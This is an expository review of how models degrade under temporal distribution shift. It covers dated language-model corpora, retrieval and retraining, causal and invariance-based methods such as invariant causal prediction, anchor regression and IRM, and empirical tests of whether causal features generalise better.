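Other researchers train models only on text written up to a given date, mainly to test forecasts without leaking the answers. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) updates a model one year at a time. *SciTBERT* (2026) trains a new model from scratch for each year, with a new token vocabulary built from text available by then. This avoids the problem with the frozen text encoder in the previous section, which had been trained on text written after some of the cutoffs.

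Language models trained on dated text can give wrong answers about events after their cutoff. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), a model limited to text up to 1999 named Bill Clinton as the winner of the US presidential elections of 1992, 2000 and 2008. Llama-3.2-3B, an ordinary open model from Meta, correctly named all five winners before its cutoff but not the 2024 winner.

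### Drift inside pretraining corpora

The text in current training collections changes a great deal over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) examines three large collections of web text that begin in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025. Documents became longer and easier to compress, and the mix of topics and parts of speech moved steadily away from that of 2013. The paper also uses a model to represent each document as a point in space. The average point in one collection moved about as far as the distance between two of the collections in 2013.

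Changes in how the web was archived also caused some of this drift. The sharpest yearly change in topics came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, expanded its coverage of popular sites. The number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the others. AI-generated text probably contributed after 2022, but most of the trends began long before.

To measure the effect on prediction, the researchers trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of each collection. They then compared each model's loss on a test year with the loss of a model trained on that year. The excess loss grew smoothly with the distance between the training and test years, and was larger when a model predicted text from after its training year than from before it.

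Without such a comparison, trends in performance are hard to interpret. Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated benchmarks. The models' accuracy at identifying the papers that a passage cited declined over the years, but their accuracy on questions about news from 2007 to 2020 rose. The same models were tested on every year of news, so other differences between years must also affect accuracy.

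The date of a web crawl is also an unreliable guide to the age of its text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) estimate that only 30–40% of the web addresses in the recent crawls they used had not appeared in an earlier crawl. The rest led to pages that had been crawled before and may not have changed since. In the agency example, a crawl from the fifth year could therefore include many old pages that still name Ames.

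### Whether scale removes the problem

A larger model can represent P(y | x) more accurately, but for undated text that distribution is an average over the periods in the training data. A larger model may be better at inferring the date from the prompt, and it can store more of the rare facts in its training data. It can't learn facts that arose after that data ended.

Lazaridou and colleagues increased the size of their model by 60%. Perplexity fell by 5.5%, but it still rose at about the same rate on newer text. By late 2019, a smaller model trained on recent data outperformed the larger one. Dhingra and colleagues found that a model trained without dates, with 11 billion parameters, scored 28.4 on changing facts, about the same as the 28.2 scored by a model trained with dates and a fifteenth the size.

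*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) provides a newer comparison, using 114 Common Crawl releases from 2013 to 2024. It retrained models from scratch about every two years in that period and tested them on later months. Their loss was higher than that of a same-size model trained on all the months, by 0.154 nats per token with 1 billion parameters and 0.163 with 3 billion. These models are small by current standards, so the results don't show how quickly a frontier model becomes outdated, but they are evidence against the claim that scale removes the problem automatically. None of these comparisons separately measured reliance on short-lived associations.

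### What retrieval can supply

Retrieval, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, works well for changed facts because the model can copy the new answer instead of recalling an old one. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this with news questions from 2009 that came with the article containing the answer. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 scored 0.47, the same as one trained up to the end of 2009. Older models did much worse than newer ones when asked, without supporting text, who held a government post in 2019.

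Copying also helps with new words. When a new or newly common word first appeared in a document, the older model's perplexity on it was 695. When the word appeared again while its first use was still in the model's memory, perplexity fell to 76.

The retrieved documents must be current, however. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that adding outdated passages to the prompt often led models back to old answers, even when they had apparently learned the newer ones. The search can also depend on outdated language. Dhingra and colleagues point out that a system might fail to match a question about the 2020 hurricane season with a passage about "Iota" if its model's training data never used that word as a hurricane's name.

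A factual document is less likely to help when an association has changed. An article about the 2020 election doesn't show how much weight a classifier should give to an attack on the president. Recent labelled examples in the prompt might, but the experiments above didn't test this.

### What retraining can update

Retraining can in principle address all three effects, up to the date of the new data. Öncel and colleagues trained six open models further on web text from after their original cutoffs. The models' average F1 score on questions about news from after those cutoffs rose by 0.043. Five models improved, by up to 0.09, and one small Llama model became slightly worse.

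The models also improved by an average of 0.028 on questions from pages published after the additional training data ended. They could not have read those answers, so learning new facts alone doesn't explain the gains. More recent background knowledge, more familiar language or better question answering in general could all have contributed.

OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved overall on true-or-false questions about later news. Its answers changed from wrong to right on 25.3% of the questions and from right to wrong on 13.1%. Some of these changes are probably lucky or unlucky guesses.

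Full retraining isn't always necessary. Li, Armandpour and colleagues updated models with each new web release, using older text for half of the training. The updated models' loss on general web text was comparable to that of models retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less compute. But they still had an excess loss of about 0.15 nats per token on text from the months after their latest update.

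How much old text to keep depends on the subject. In the same study, mixing in older text improved predictions about mathematics and NumPy, a long-established programming library, but worsened them for PyTorch, a newer library that changes faster. Thomas and colleagues similarly found that training on only the last five years of text usually gave lower loss on the next year's web text and medical abstracts than training on everything, but had no clear benefit for scientific preprints on arXiv.

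A shorter window can help with facts that have changed because it gives recent years more weight in the averaging formula. If the developer in the agency example kept only the last two years of text, those years would have weights of 25/55 and 30/55, and Boyd would become the most likely answer, at 55%. But this would discard most of the evidence about facts that hadn't changed.

Retraining on new text isn't enough to correct an association between text and labels. In the politicians' tweets, new labels raised the score from 48.4 to 78.0. New labels also help newer models, though less. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to identify the type of weakness behind a reported software vulnerability. When all the labelled examples came from the most recent year, accuracy on the following year was an average of 2.6 points higher than when the same number came from all earlier years. The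 improvement could reflect new kinds of vulnerability or changes in how experts label them, as well as cues that had lost their meaning.

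## The argument that causal relations outlast correlations

Retraining with new labels lets a model relearn a relation after it has changed. A more ambitious approach is to build the model only on relations that will last. Economists and statisticians have long argued that these are the causal relations.

### Autonomy and the Lucas critique

The economist Trygve Haavelmo made the argument in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), using the example of a car. Tests on a flat, dry road can accurately relate how far the driver presses the throttle to how fast the car goes. But this relation could break down if some part of the car changed, while the laws governing the other parts would still hold. Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the extent that it continues to hold when other parts of the system change.

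Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made a similar argument against the models that governments used to choose policies. Those models described how people had behaved under past policies. But people act partly on what they expect, and a new policy changes their expectations, so the fitted relations can fail when a government relies on them to choose one.

One of Lucas's cases was the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that, in percentages (the numbers are invented),

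> unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

and that people expected 2% inflation throughout the training period. A model that used only inflation would learn that 6% inflation goes with 3% unemployment. If a government then held inflation at 6%, people would come to expect it, and unemployment would return to 5%. The equation above would still be correct. The fitted model fails because it left out expected inflation, which is one of the causes of unemployment.

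### The worst-case theorem

Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives a modern version of the argument, which concerns prediction error. It starts from an equation for how the outcome arises,

> Y ← f(causal parents of Y, ε),

where ε is noise that is independent of the parents. There are three premises:

- The recorded inputs include all the causal parents, and no hidden confounder links them to the outcome.
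- The function f and the distribution of ε are the same in every environment.
- Environments differ only in the distribution of the inputs, which may change by any amount.

For linear models and squared error, the predictor with the smallest worst-case error is then the one that uses the true causal coefficients β. The reason is fairly simple. If Y = X·β + ε, a predictor with coefficients b has the error

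> Y − X·b = ε + X·(β − b).

When b = β, the mean squared error equals the variance of ε in every environment. If any coefficient differs from its causal value, an environment that shifts that input far enough makes the error arbitrarily large. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) proves a similar result for any set of inputs whose relation to the outcome is invariant.

This guarantee can be expensive. In an example from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, X₁ is a cause of the outcome and X₂ is an effect of it:

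> X₁ = noise with variance 10,
>
> Y = X₁ + noise with variance 10,
>
> X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

Least squares puts a weight of 1/11 on the cause, X₁, and 10/11 on the effect, X₂, and its mean squared error is 0.91. The causal predictor uses only X₁ and has an error of 10. If X₂ later becomes noisier, the causal predictor does better only once the noise variance exceeds 12, twelve times its old value. The theorem favours the causal predictor because it allows changes of any size, but a forecaster may have good reason to expect smaller ones. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) notes that the predictor with the best worst-case performance may not be the best one in a given new environment.

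### How the premises fail over time

The inflation example violates the first premise because a causal parent is missing. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) point out in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* that recording an indirect cause in its place may not help. Suppose that smoking causes cancer only through the tar that reaches the lungs. If manufacturers reduce the tar in cigarettes, the relation between smoking and cancer will change, while the relation between tar and cancer stays the same.

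The second premise fails when something, such as a new treatment, changes the mechanism that produces the outcome, or when the definition of the outcome changes. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, use the example of hospitals that diagnose pneumonia by different criteria. The same lungs can then receive different labels, so in general no features of the X-ray have the same relation to the diagnosis at every hospital. The move from the Sepsis-2 definition to Sepsis-3 created the same problem between time periods.

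A change in which cases enter the data can violate the third premise. Suppose a hospital starts sending patients home early if they respond well to treatment. Among patients admitted with the same severity, those who remain will be more likely to die than before, even though severity still affects each patient in the same way.

The inputs may also include no causal parents of the label. The yearbook portraits contain only effects of the student's sex, so a predictor built on causal parents would ignore the picture and give every student the same probability. In a dialogue in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, one character argues that most image classification is causal, because the model predicts labels that people assigned by looking at the pixels. This is reasonable if annotators produced the labels and agree on how to assign them. The other character points out that it doesn't apply when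 a model has to predict a biopsy result from an X-ray.

A model could also use stable inputs that aren't causes. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that using only a subset of the stable inputs can give a smaller worst-case error than using all of them.

### Searching for invariant inputs

The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the causal parents. Peters and colleagues' method for finding them, invariant causal prediction, reverses Haavelmo's reasoning. If causal relations are invariant, a set of inputs whose relation to the outcome varies can't be the complete set of causes. For every set of inputs, the method tests whether the distribution of the outcome given those inputs is the same in all environments. It then selects only the inputs that appear in every set that passed.

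Suppose that Y is X₁ plus noise and X₂ is Y plus noise, with both noise variances equal to 1, and that only the variance of X₁ differs between two periods. With enough data, the test rejects the empty set because the variance of Y has changed, and it rejects X₂ alone because the best coefficient for predicting Y from X₂ has changed. It accepts X₁ alone, and it also accepts X₁ and X₂ together because the way Y produces X₂ has not changed. Only X₁, the true cause, is in both accepted sets. Someone who chose the accepted set with the best fit would also keep X₂, and their predictions could get worse if its relation to Y changed later.

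If the test wrongly rejects an invariant set with probability at most α, then all the selected inputs are causal parents with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even if the environments are identical, but then every set tends to pass, including the empty one, so the method usually selects nothing.

The environments can be periods of time. Bühlmann suggests dividing economic data into blocks of consecutive dates and treating all future economic conditions as the unobserved environments. The method works without information about what changed between blocks, as long as the change didn't act directly on the outcome.

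In practice the method has two drawbacks. The number of sets doubles with each input, so 20 inputs already give about a million sets. The selection is also often empty, according to Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*. Their alternative gives each set S a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it:

> P(S | data) ∝ P(S) × ∏ [ g(y | x_S) / p_e(y | x_S) ].

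The product runs over all examples. In each ratio, g is the relation fitted to all environments together and p_e is the relation fitted to the example's own environment. A set loses probability if separate relations fit much better than a single shared one. Wu and colleagues prove that the probability concentrates on the true invariant set if there is only one, and does so faster when the environments differ more. They also ran an approximate version, which avoids checking every set, on gene data with 6,169 inputs.

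### Protection against shifts of limited size

Anchor regression is a compromise between the best average fit and protection against unlimited change. An anchor is a variable from outside the system that shifts it, and *Anchor regression* (2018) lists periods of time among the possible anchors. If the anchor is the year, each residual splits into the average residual for that year and a remainder. The method then minimises

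> mean squared remainder + γ × mean squared yearly average.

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. Larger values penalise a model whose predictions are systematically too high in some years and too low in others. Suppose model A has a mean squared remainder of 1.0 and a mean squared yearly average of 0.5, while model B has 1.4 and 0.2. Least squares selects A, because its total is 1.5 and B's is 1.6. With γ = 4, the totals are 3.0 for A and 2.2 for B, so the method selects B.

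Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) summarise the guarantee in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*. In a linear system, the method minimises the worst-case error over shifts that have the same directions as those in the training data and a mean square up to γ times as large. With γ = 4, it protects against shifts twice as large as those in the training data. The guarantee holds even with hidden confounders and shifts that act directly on the outcome, so it needs much weaker assumptions than the worst-case theorem.

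For a steady trend, however, γ has to grow quickly as the target year gets later. If the anchor is the year number and the training years are −1, 0 and 1, the anchor's mean square is 2/3. Protection for year 5 then requires a γ of 25 divided by 2/3, or 37.5, and protection for year 10 requires 150. The method also gives no protection against shifts in directions absent from the training years.

### Invariant risk minimisation

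The methods above need inputs that correspond to meaningful variables. A single pixel is neither a cause of the label nor a stable feature, so for images a model must also learn which features to use. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to learn features Φ for which one and the same classifier w is the best in every environment. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, the objective is

> minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
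>
> subject to w minimising the loss Rₑ on the features Φ in every environment e.

This is very hard to optimise, because each constraint is an optimisation problem itself. The practical version, called IRMv1, fixes w as a single number that multiplies the model's output f:

> minimise Σₑ { Rₑ(f) + λ [ dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1 ]² }.

The derivative is zero if scaling all of the model's outputs up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. With log loss, the penalty therefore discourages a model from being overconfident in one environment and underconfident in another. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the fit.

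In Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit test, colour predicts the correct label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. Shape predicts it 75% of the time in all three. The table shows the average accuracies over ten runs.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
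| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

IRM learned to rely mostly on shape. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that the original experiment chose IRM's settings using accuracy in the test environment, which a developer preparing for a future change wouldn't know, and chose ERM's arbitrarily. In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma measured accuracy on coloured digits of 50.0% for IRM, the same as guessing, and 30.9% for ERM.

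### Proved failures of IRM

Kamath and colleagues found that the practical version of IRM can fail even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They reduced the coloured digits to two binary inputs, shape and colour. Shape predicted the label correctly 90% of the time in every environment, while colour did so 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. Measured as half the squared error, the test loss was 0.18 for the truly invariant predictor, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the practical version of IRM as λ grew very large.

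All three predictors followed shape whenever the two inputs disagreed, so they had the same accuracy. The practical form did worse because colour affected its confidence even more than it affected ERM's. Its penalty measures only whether rescaling all the outputs together would help, and some predictors that use colour pass that test in every environment. Adding more training environments didn't help if colour was right more than 72% of the time in each. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on a matching set of coloured digits, IRM did about as badly as ERM, but not worse.

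In small samples, noise makes every relation differ slightly between environments, so the only exactly invariant predictor may be one that ignores the input. When Kamath and colleagues altered the error rates of three environments by at most half a percentage point, the strict form of the method learned to ignore both shape and colour.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studied how many environments IRM needs. In the paper's model, the label influences some features in the same way everywhere and others in a way that depends on the environment. If the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the invariant predictor when there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features. With fewer environments, its solution relies on unstable features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training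 loss than the invariant one.

This condition is hard to meet with dated data. Wild-Time's portraits cover 41 training years, so they provide at most 41 yearly environments, and changes in hair, clothing, cameras and lighting could easily have more than 41 dimensions.

The result is worse for non-linear mixtures. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictor almost satisfies IRM's penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the invariant predictor on the training distribution, but gives the same answers as ERM on nearly all data from sufficiently different environments. If the unstable correlations reverse in those environments, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. The proof does not show that training will find such a predictor, but the objective does not rule it out.

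Kaur and colleagues show that no single kind of invariance suits every problem. If an unstable attribute, such as hairstyle, is an effect of the outcome, the learned features should be independent of the attribute among examples with the same outcome. If a hidden confounder links the attribute to the outcome, the features should instead be independent of the attribute overall. In general, we can't tell from the data which case applies, so someone has to know how the correlation arose.

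Slavutsky and Blei drop the invariance requirement. They let each environment raise or lower the log-odds of the outcome by its own random amount, estimate how much these amounts vary, and average over them when predicting in a new environment. For a two-class outcome, the averaging changes the model's confidence but not its answers. If the random amount has a standard deviation of 1, a prediction of 90% becomes about 87%. On one task, predicting whether molecules are active in a laboratory test, this model was right 90.8% of the time, compared with 86.2% for IRM and 81.0% for ERM. The model is designed for good average performance, not for the worst case. It also treats environments as independent draws, an assumption that fits data from different hospitals better than data from consecutive years with a trend.

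### What past years can reveal

The methods that compare environments all rely on differences between them. Suppose that in the yearbook example, hairstyle predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in every training year, clothing does so 75% of the time, and nothing else changes between years. Invariant causal prediction then accepts every set of features, so it selects no features. Anchor regression has no differences between years to penalise, so it gives the same answer as least squares. IRM keeps both features, because the model that uses both is the best one in each year. If fashion later reverses, IRM's accuracy falls to 10%, the same as ERM's.

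If the hairstyle is instead right 95%, 90% and 85% of the time in three successive years, its instability becomes visible. A model that always trusts the hairstyle at 90% is underconfident in the first year and overconfident in the third. The derivative in IRM's penalty is

> log 9 × (0.9 − q),

where q is the hairstyle's accuracy that year, or −0.11, 0 and 0.11 for the three years. The clothing model has a derivative of zero every year, but its loss is 0.237 nats higher per year on average. The penalised objective therefore prefers the clothing model to the hairstyle model only if λ is more than about 29. A developer has to choose λ without seeing the future, and a small value would leave the shortcut in place.

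The amount of data matters too. With 1,000 portraits a year, the ratios in Wu and colleagues' formula would give overwhelming evidence against the hairstyle's accuracy being stable, about 29 nats. With 100 a year, they would give 2.9 nats, or odds of about 18 to 1. If the accuracy fell by only one point a year, from 91% to 89%, even 1,000 portraits a year would give odds of just 3 to 1. Yet 15 years after the training data ended, that decline would bring the accuracy down to 74%, the level at which the original model lost its advantage over clothing.

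These methods therefore need past variation, but past variation is not sufficient. Kamath and colleagues prove that even when environments change continuously along a path, a relation that is invariant over the first quarter of the path can vary later. They also prove that if the path is analytic, meaning that any short stretch mathematically determines the rest, and the sets of inputs and outcomes are finite, almost any two points on the path are enough to identify the relations that are invariant along all of it. But changes in fashion, medicine and policy need not follow an analytic path, and a sudden change of rules doesn't. On Wild-Time's dated data, IRM mostly failed to beat ERM.

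Variation between places can sometimes replace variation over time. If schools in different regions adopted a hairstyle at different times, splitting the portraits by region might expose the hairstyle as a spurious cue even if the national average stayed at 90%. Random splits don't help, because each part has the same distribution. *Invariant Risk Minimization* also warns that splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations.

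Yang and colleagues try to do without observed variation. They assume that the outcome is a causal function of the inputs plus noise that is independent of the function's value. The causal predictor's average squared error is then the same whether it predicts a high value or a low one. Their method creates synthetic environments by giving more weight to examples with certain predicted values, and penalises a model if its error differs between these environments.

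The assumption about the noise stands in for the missing history, and a single distribution can't confirm that the resulting function is causal. Other functions can also have constant error, so identifying the causal one requires a further condition. In the earlier example with X₁ and X₂, if all the noise is normally distributed, the least-squares predictor that uses both inputs also has constant error, so the criterion wouldn't reject it even though X₂ is an effect. The assumption also doesn't suit yes-or-no outcomes, whose noise depends on the predicted probability.

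### Re-estimating unstable features

A rival approach keeps the unstable features and updates what they mean. In Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, the input x depends on the outcome y and on a second attribute z, such as the patient's sex in a chest X-ray. The joint frequency of y and z may change, but p(x | y, z) must stay the same. The method first trains a classifier to predict y and z together and calibrates its probabilities. It then corrects each prediction for the new frequencies:

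> p_new(y, z | x) ∝ p_old(y, z | x) × p_new(y, z) / p_old(y, z).

A procedure called expectation–maximisation estimates the new frequencies from unlabelled data. It starts with the old frequencies, uses them to compute probabilities for all the new examples, averages those probabilities to get better frequencies, and repeats.

In the yearbook example, after a complete reversal, 30% of the portraits with a girlish hairstyle have girlish clothing. The procedure starts from the old estimate that 90% of these portraits show girls. Its next estimates are 81%, 69% and 56%, and they eventually settle at the correct 10%. Eastwood and colleagues' method solved the same problem with one equation. It needs no labels for the hairstyle, but someone must specify which feature is stable. Sun and colleagues' method needs training examples with labels for z, so someone must identify the unstable attribute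 in advance.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on X-rays by varying the correlation between sex and fluid around the lungs. ERM did steadily worse as the correlation moved away from its training value, while models trained to ignore sex performed about equally well throughout. The re-estimated model beat those invariant models except when sex and the fluid were independent, where sex carries no useful information. The method's average accuracy was higher than ERM's on Waterbirds (95.2% compared with 93.2%) but lower on CivilComments (85.0% compared with 88.0%).

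The main risk is that the supposedly stable relation has changed as well. Suppose the hairstyle is still right 90% of the time, but clothing has fallen from 75% to 65%. Girlish clothing would then appear in 62% of portraits with a girlish hairstyle. A method that still assumes 75% for clothing would estimate that the hairstyle is right only 74% of the time, and so attribute the change to the wrong feature. Sun and colleagues note that p(x | y, z) is more likely to stay fixed if z includes more of the things that vary, but each addition requires more labels and makes the frequencies harder to estimate.

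The procedure also needs enough recent data. After the complete reversal, an estimate would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points if it used 64 portraits with a girlish hairstyle, and about 4 if it used 512. If fashion is changing quickly, the older portraits in the larger sample may be out of date.

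## Tests of whether causal features predict better elsewhere

The argument for causal features is fairly easy to test when experts already know which inputs are causes. A model that uses only the causes should lose less accuracy in a new environment than a model that uses every input. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested this on 16 real prediction tasks. The causal features did not give better accuracy on any of them.

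### Sixteen tasks and four kinds of feature

In each task, a model predicts the answer to a yes-or-no question about one row of a table, such as whether a person has diabetes, voted in a presidential election or will die in hospital. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a 2023 benchmark that divides each dataset into a training population and a different test population. The researchers call these populations "domains", which here means the same as "environments".

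They sorted the inputs using published research and advice from a medical practitioner:

- Causal features almost certainly influence the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue. For diabetes, these include sex, education and past smoking.
- Arguably causal features include all of the above, plus inputs that plausibly influence the outcome but may also respond to it. Obesity and exercise affect the risk of diabetes, but a diagnosis also changes how people live.
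- Anticausal features are almost certainly effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure in people with diabetes.
- Other features, such as the year of the survey, have no clear causal link to the outcome.

For every task, the researchers trained at least 12 types of model, including boosted decision trees and several kinds of neural network, on each set of features. Eight tasks had enough training domains to add methods that compare domains, such as IRM. The researchers tried 50 settings for each method and chose among them using only data from the training domain. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison.

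### All features did at least as well everywhere

In all 16 tasks, within statistical error, models with all the features had the best accuracy in both the training domain and the new one. Models with the arguably causal features came second, and models with only the causal features came last.

The causal features did not reduce the drop between domains either. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with the causal ones. The one exception was hospital mortality, where the model with causal features lost less accuracy because it predicted that every patient would survive. The drops with all features and with the arguably causal ones were indistinguishable in 15 tasks.

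One of the largest gaps between feature sets was in predicting whether an employed adult earns at least $56,000. The models were trained on eight of the nine US census divisions and tested on the ninth, New England. Only four of the 23 inputs counted as causal: age, sex, race and place of birth. Education, occupation and working hours counted only as arguably causal, because income also affects what people can study and which jobs they take.

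Reddy and colleagues later published accuracies for this task. An ordinary neural network had an accuracy of 82.9% in the training divisions and 81.5% in New England. IRM's accuracies were 67.9% and 60.2%. Its drop of 7.71 points exactly matches the one Nastl and Hardt report for a model that always predicts the more common answer, so IRM's predictions almost certainly did not depend on its inputs.

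The size of a drop in accuracy can also mislead. These numbers imply that about 32% of workers in the training divisions earned $56,000 or more, compared with 40% in New England. A model with weak inputs mostly predicts the majority answer, which here is earning less than $56,000, so its accuracy falls when that answer becomes less common, even if it doesn't rely on any unstable feature. Models with only causal features behaved much like this in seven of the 16 tasks.

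In the diabetes task, the ranking of the feature sets rests on very small differences in accuracy. The models were trained on White respondents and tested on respondents of other races. Whichever features they used, the best models were right about 87–88% of the time for White respondents and 82–84% for the others. When people with and without diabetes were weighted equally, accuracy was never far above 50%.

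The causal sets were also small, with five of 7,491 inputs in the two intensive-care tasks. The worst-case theorem requires every causal parent, and five inputs are very unlikely to be all the causes of death in hospital. Comparing arguably causal features with all features is therefore a fairer test of the theorem, and the gap in that comparison was much smaller.

### Groups and places instead of periods

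None of the 16 test domains is a later period. Some are groups of people defined by race, disability, citizenship or type of health insurance. Others are regions, schools or kinds of college. In the sepsis task, the new domain consists of patients who have been in intensive care for more than 47 hours, so it differs by length of stay rather than calendar period.

The results are therefore only indirect evidence about change over time. Some changes between years resemble changes between places, for example when a new mix of people enters the data or a government changes who qualifies for a benefit. But regions surveyed in the same years share much of their technology, law and fashion. A correlation that held across the whole United States in those years and vanished afterwards would look stable in this test. Several tasks included the survey year among the inputs, which helps only if the test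 data come from years the model has already seen.

Some of the domains also violate the theorem's assumptions by design. In the hypertension task, the models were trained on people of normal or low weight and tested on people who were overweight or obese. Obesity raises blood pressure, so a cause of the outcome changed between training and testing, but the inputs did not include body-mass category.

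### Effects, searches and one causal feature that did harm

Five tasks had clearly anticausal features, meaning effects of the outcome. By themselves, these features predicted no better in the training domain than always guessing the majority answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. Evidently, an effect of the outcome can help prediction even in a population where it is not very reliable alone.

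No method designed to find causal or invariant relations beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction, which tests every set of inputs for a stable relation to the outcome, was practical for six tasks. In four it rejected every set, and in a fifth it identified no causes. In the sixth, on unemployment, it selected whether the person had worked in the previous week, which is an effect of being unemployed. Another causal search method, the PC algorithm, selected high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes.

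The researchers also checked whether a few wrong labels could explain their result. They tried 500 random subsets of the inputs in each of 14 tasks, and in 13 no subset did significantly better than the full set. The exception was predicting whether students at a new set of schools would answer a question correctly. Every subset that did better left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill is one of the study's clearest causes, but the mix of skills differed greatly between schools. A causal feature can hurt predictions if the new environment contains values that were rare in training.

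### Whether the causal features were stable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that these results are less surprising than they seem. They looked at the income, voting and public health insurance tasks, where the causal features did especially badly. Nastl and Hardt had measured how much each input's relation to the outcome changed between domains. This relation changed most for many of the inputs labelled causal, including race and place of birth in the income task, and hardly changed for many non-causal inputs. A model with all the features could use those stable inputs.

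Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or there were hidden confounders. A third possibility is that the relation between race and income changed because education is distributed differently in New England, even if race and education together predict income exactly as before. The theorem only requires the distribution of income given all its causes together to stay the same.

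The measure of change is also hard to interpret. For the hypertension task, it is 0.04 for all the inputs together but tens of thousands for some individual inputs. Comparisons between inputs may therefore depend partly on how each input is coded.

Their second argument is a small simulation. It generates the outcome from one causal feature x and several non-causal features r:

> y = a x + s (b · r) + noise with variance 1.

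In training, s = 1. If s stays at 1 in the test data, a linear regression on all the features predicts better than one on x alone. If s changes to −1, which reverses the non-causal relation, the regression on x alone predicts better.

A short calculation shows how much change is needed. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the regressions have learned their training relations exactly, the mean squared errors in the new domain are

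> all features: 1 + (1 − s)² ‖b‖²,
>
> causal feature only: 1 + s² ‖b‖².

The two are equal at s = 1/2, so the model with all features loses its advantage once the non-causal relation has weakened by half, well before that relation reverses.

The simulation's result depends on which relation is stable, not on which is causal. In the equation, r and x contribute to y in the same way except for the factor s. If the coefficient of x had reversed instead, the model that used only the "causal" feature would have done badly.

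This also weakens their complaint that Nastl and Hardt did not check whether features were stable before calling them causal. Such a check might have produced a better model, but it would have made the test circular, since the question was whether causal features are more stable than other features.

### Inputs that stand in for a missing cause

Reddy and colleagues accept that non-causal features help prediction and attribute the benefit to hidden confounders. When a hidden confounder shifts, the relation between the recorded causes and the outcome changes too, but a non-causal feature that is correlated with the confounder can partly substitute for the confounder as an input.

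In the earlier example of smokers in hazardous jobs, suppose that 20% of these smokers develop cancer, compared with 10% of other smokers, and that the share of smokers in hazardous jobs falls from 50% to 10% (all numbers are invented). A model trained before this change, whose only input is whether someone smokes, learns a 15% risk for smokers, but their true average risk falls to 11%.

Now suppose the records also contain a job title that correctly indicates whether the job is hazardous 90% of the time. The title doesn't cause cancer, but the model learns a risk of 19% for smokers whose title sounds hazardous and 11% for other smokers. After the change, 18% of smokers have a hazardous-sounding title, so the average prediction is 12.4%. Including the job title cuts the error from 4 percentage points to 1.4.

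Some of Nastl and Hardt's results fit this explanation. In the income task, predictions for New England got worse when employer-provided health insurance was removed from the features. The insurance probably doesn't cause high pay, but it indicates what kind of employer a person has.

Reddy and colleagues try to make the argument general with a decomposition of predictive information, the mutual information between the outcome Y and the model's prediction Ŷ. If Φ stands for the learned features and E for the environment, then

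> I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y | E) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | Φ) − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ).

The four terms measure, in order, how much information the features carry about the outcome within an environment, how much the outcome's frequency varies between environments (label shift), how much the relation between features and outcome varies between environments (concept shift), and how much information the prediction does not use. The published version averages this equation with a second one, in which the features and the outcome swap roles in the two middle terms.

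They then argue that the terms for label shift and concept shift cancel when there is a hidden confounder. If so, a model should learn as much as it can within each environment instead of searching for one invariant relation. But the terms cancel only if the features carry as much information about the outcome in the pooled data as they do within each environment. This condition fails when a feature's relation to the outcome reverses between two equally common environments, because the feature is then informative within each environment but carries no information in the pooled data.

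Predictive information is also an odd target when correlations can reverse. As the paper acknowledges, a classifier that is always wrong has as much predictive information as one that is always right. In the yearbook example, the old model's predictive information would stay the same even if fashion reversed completely.

The argument about missing causes doesn't depend on that theorem. In a simulation with a known hidden confounder, adding up to 20 non-causal inputs that reflected the confounder steadily reduced the error in new environments. Reducing the noise in a single such input also reduced the error.

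Their accuracies on real data, averaged over several of the TableShift tasks, support the same conclusion less clearly:

| Model | Tested on | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | Training domain | 81.2% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | New domain | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
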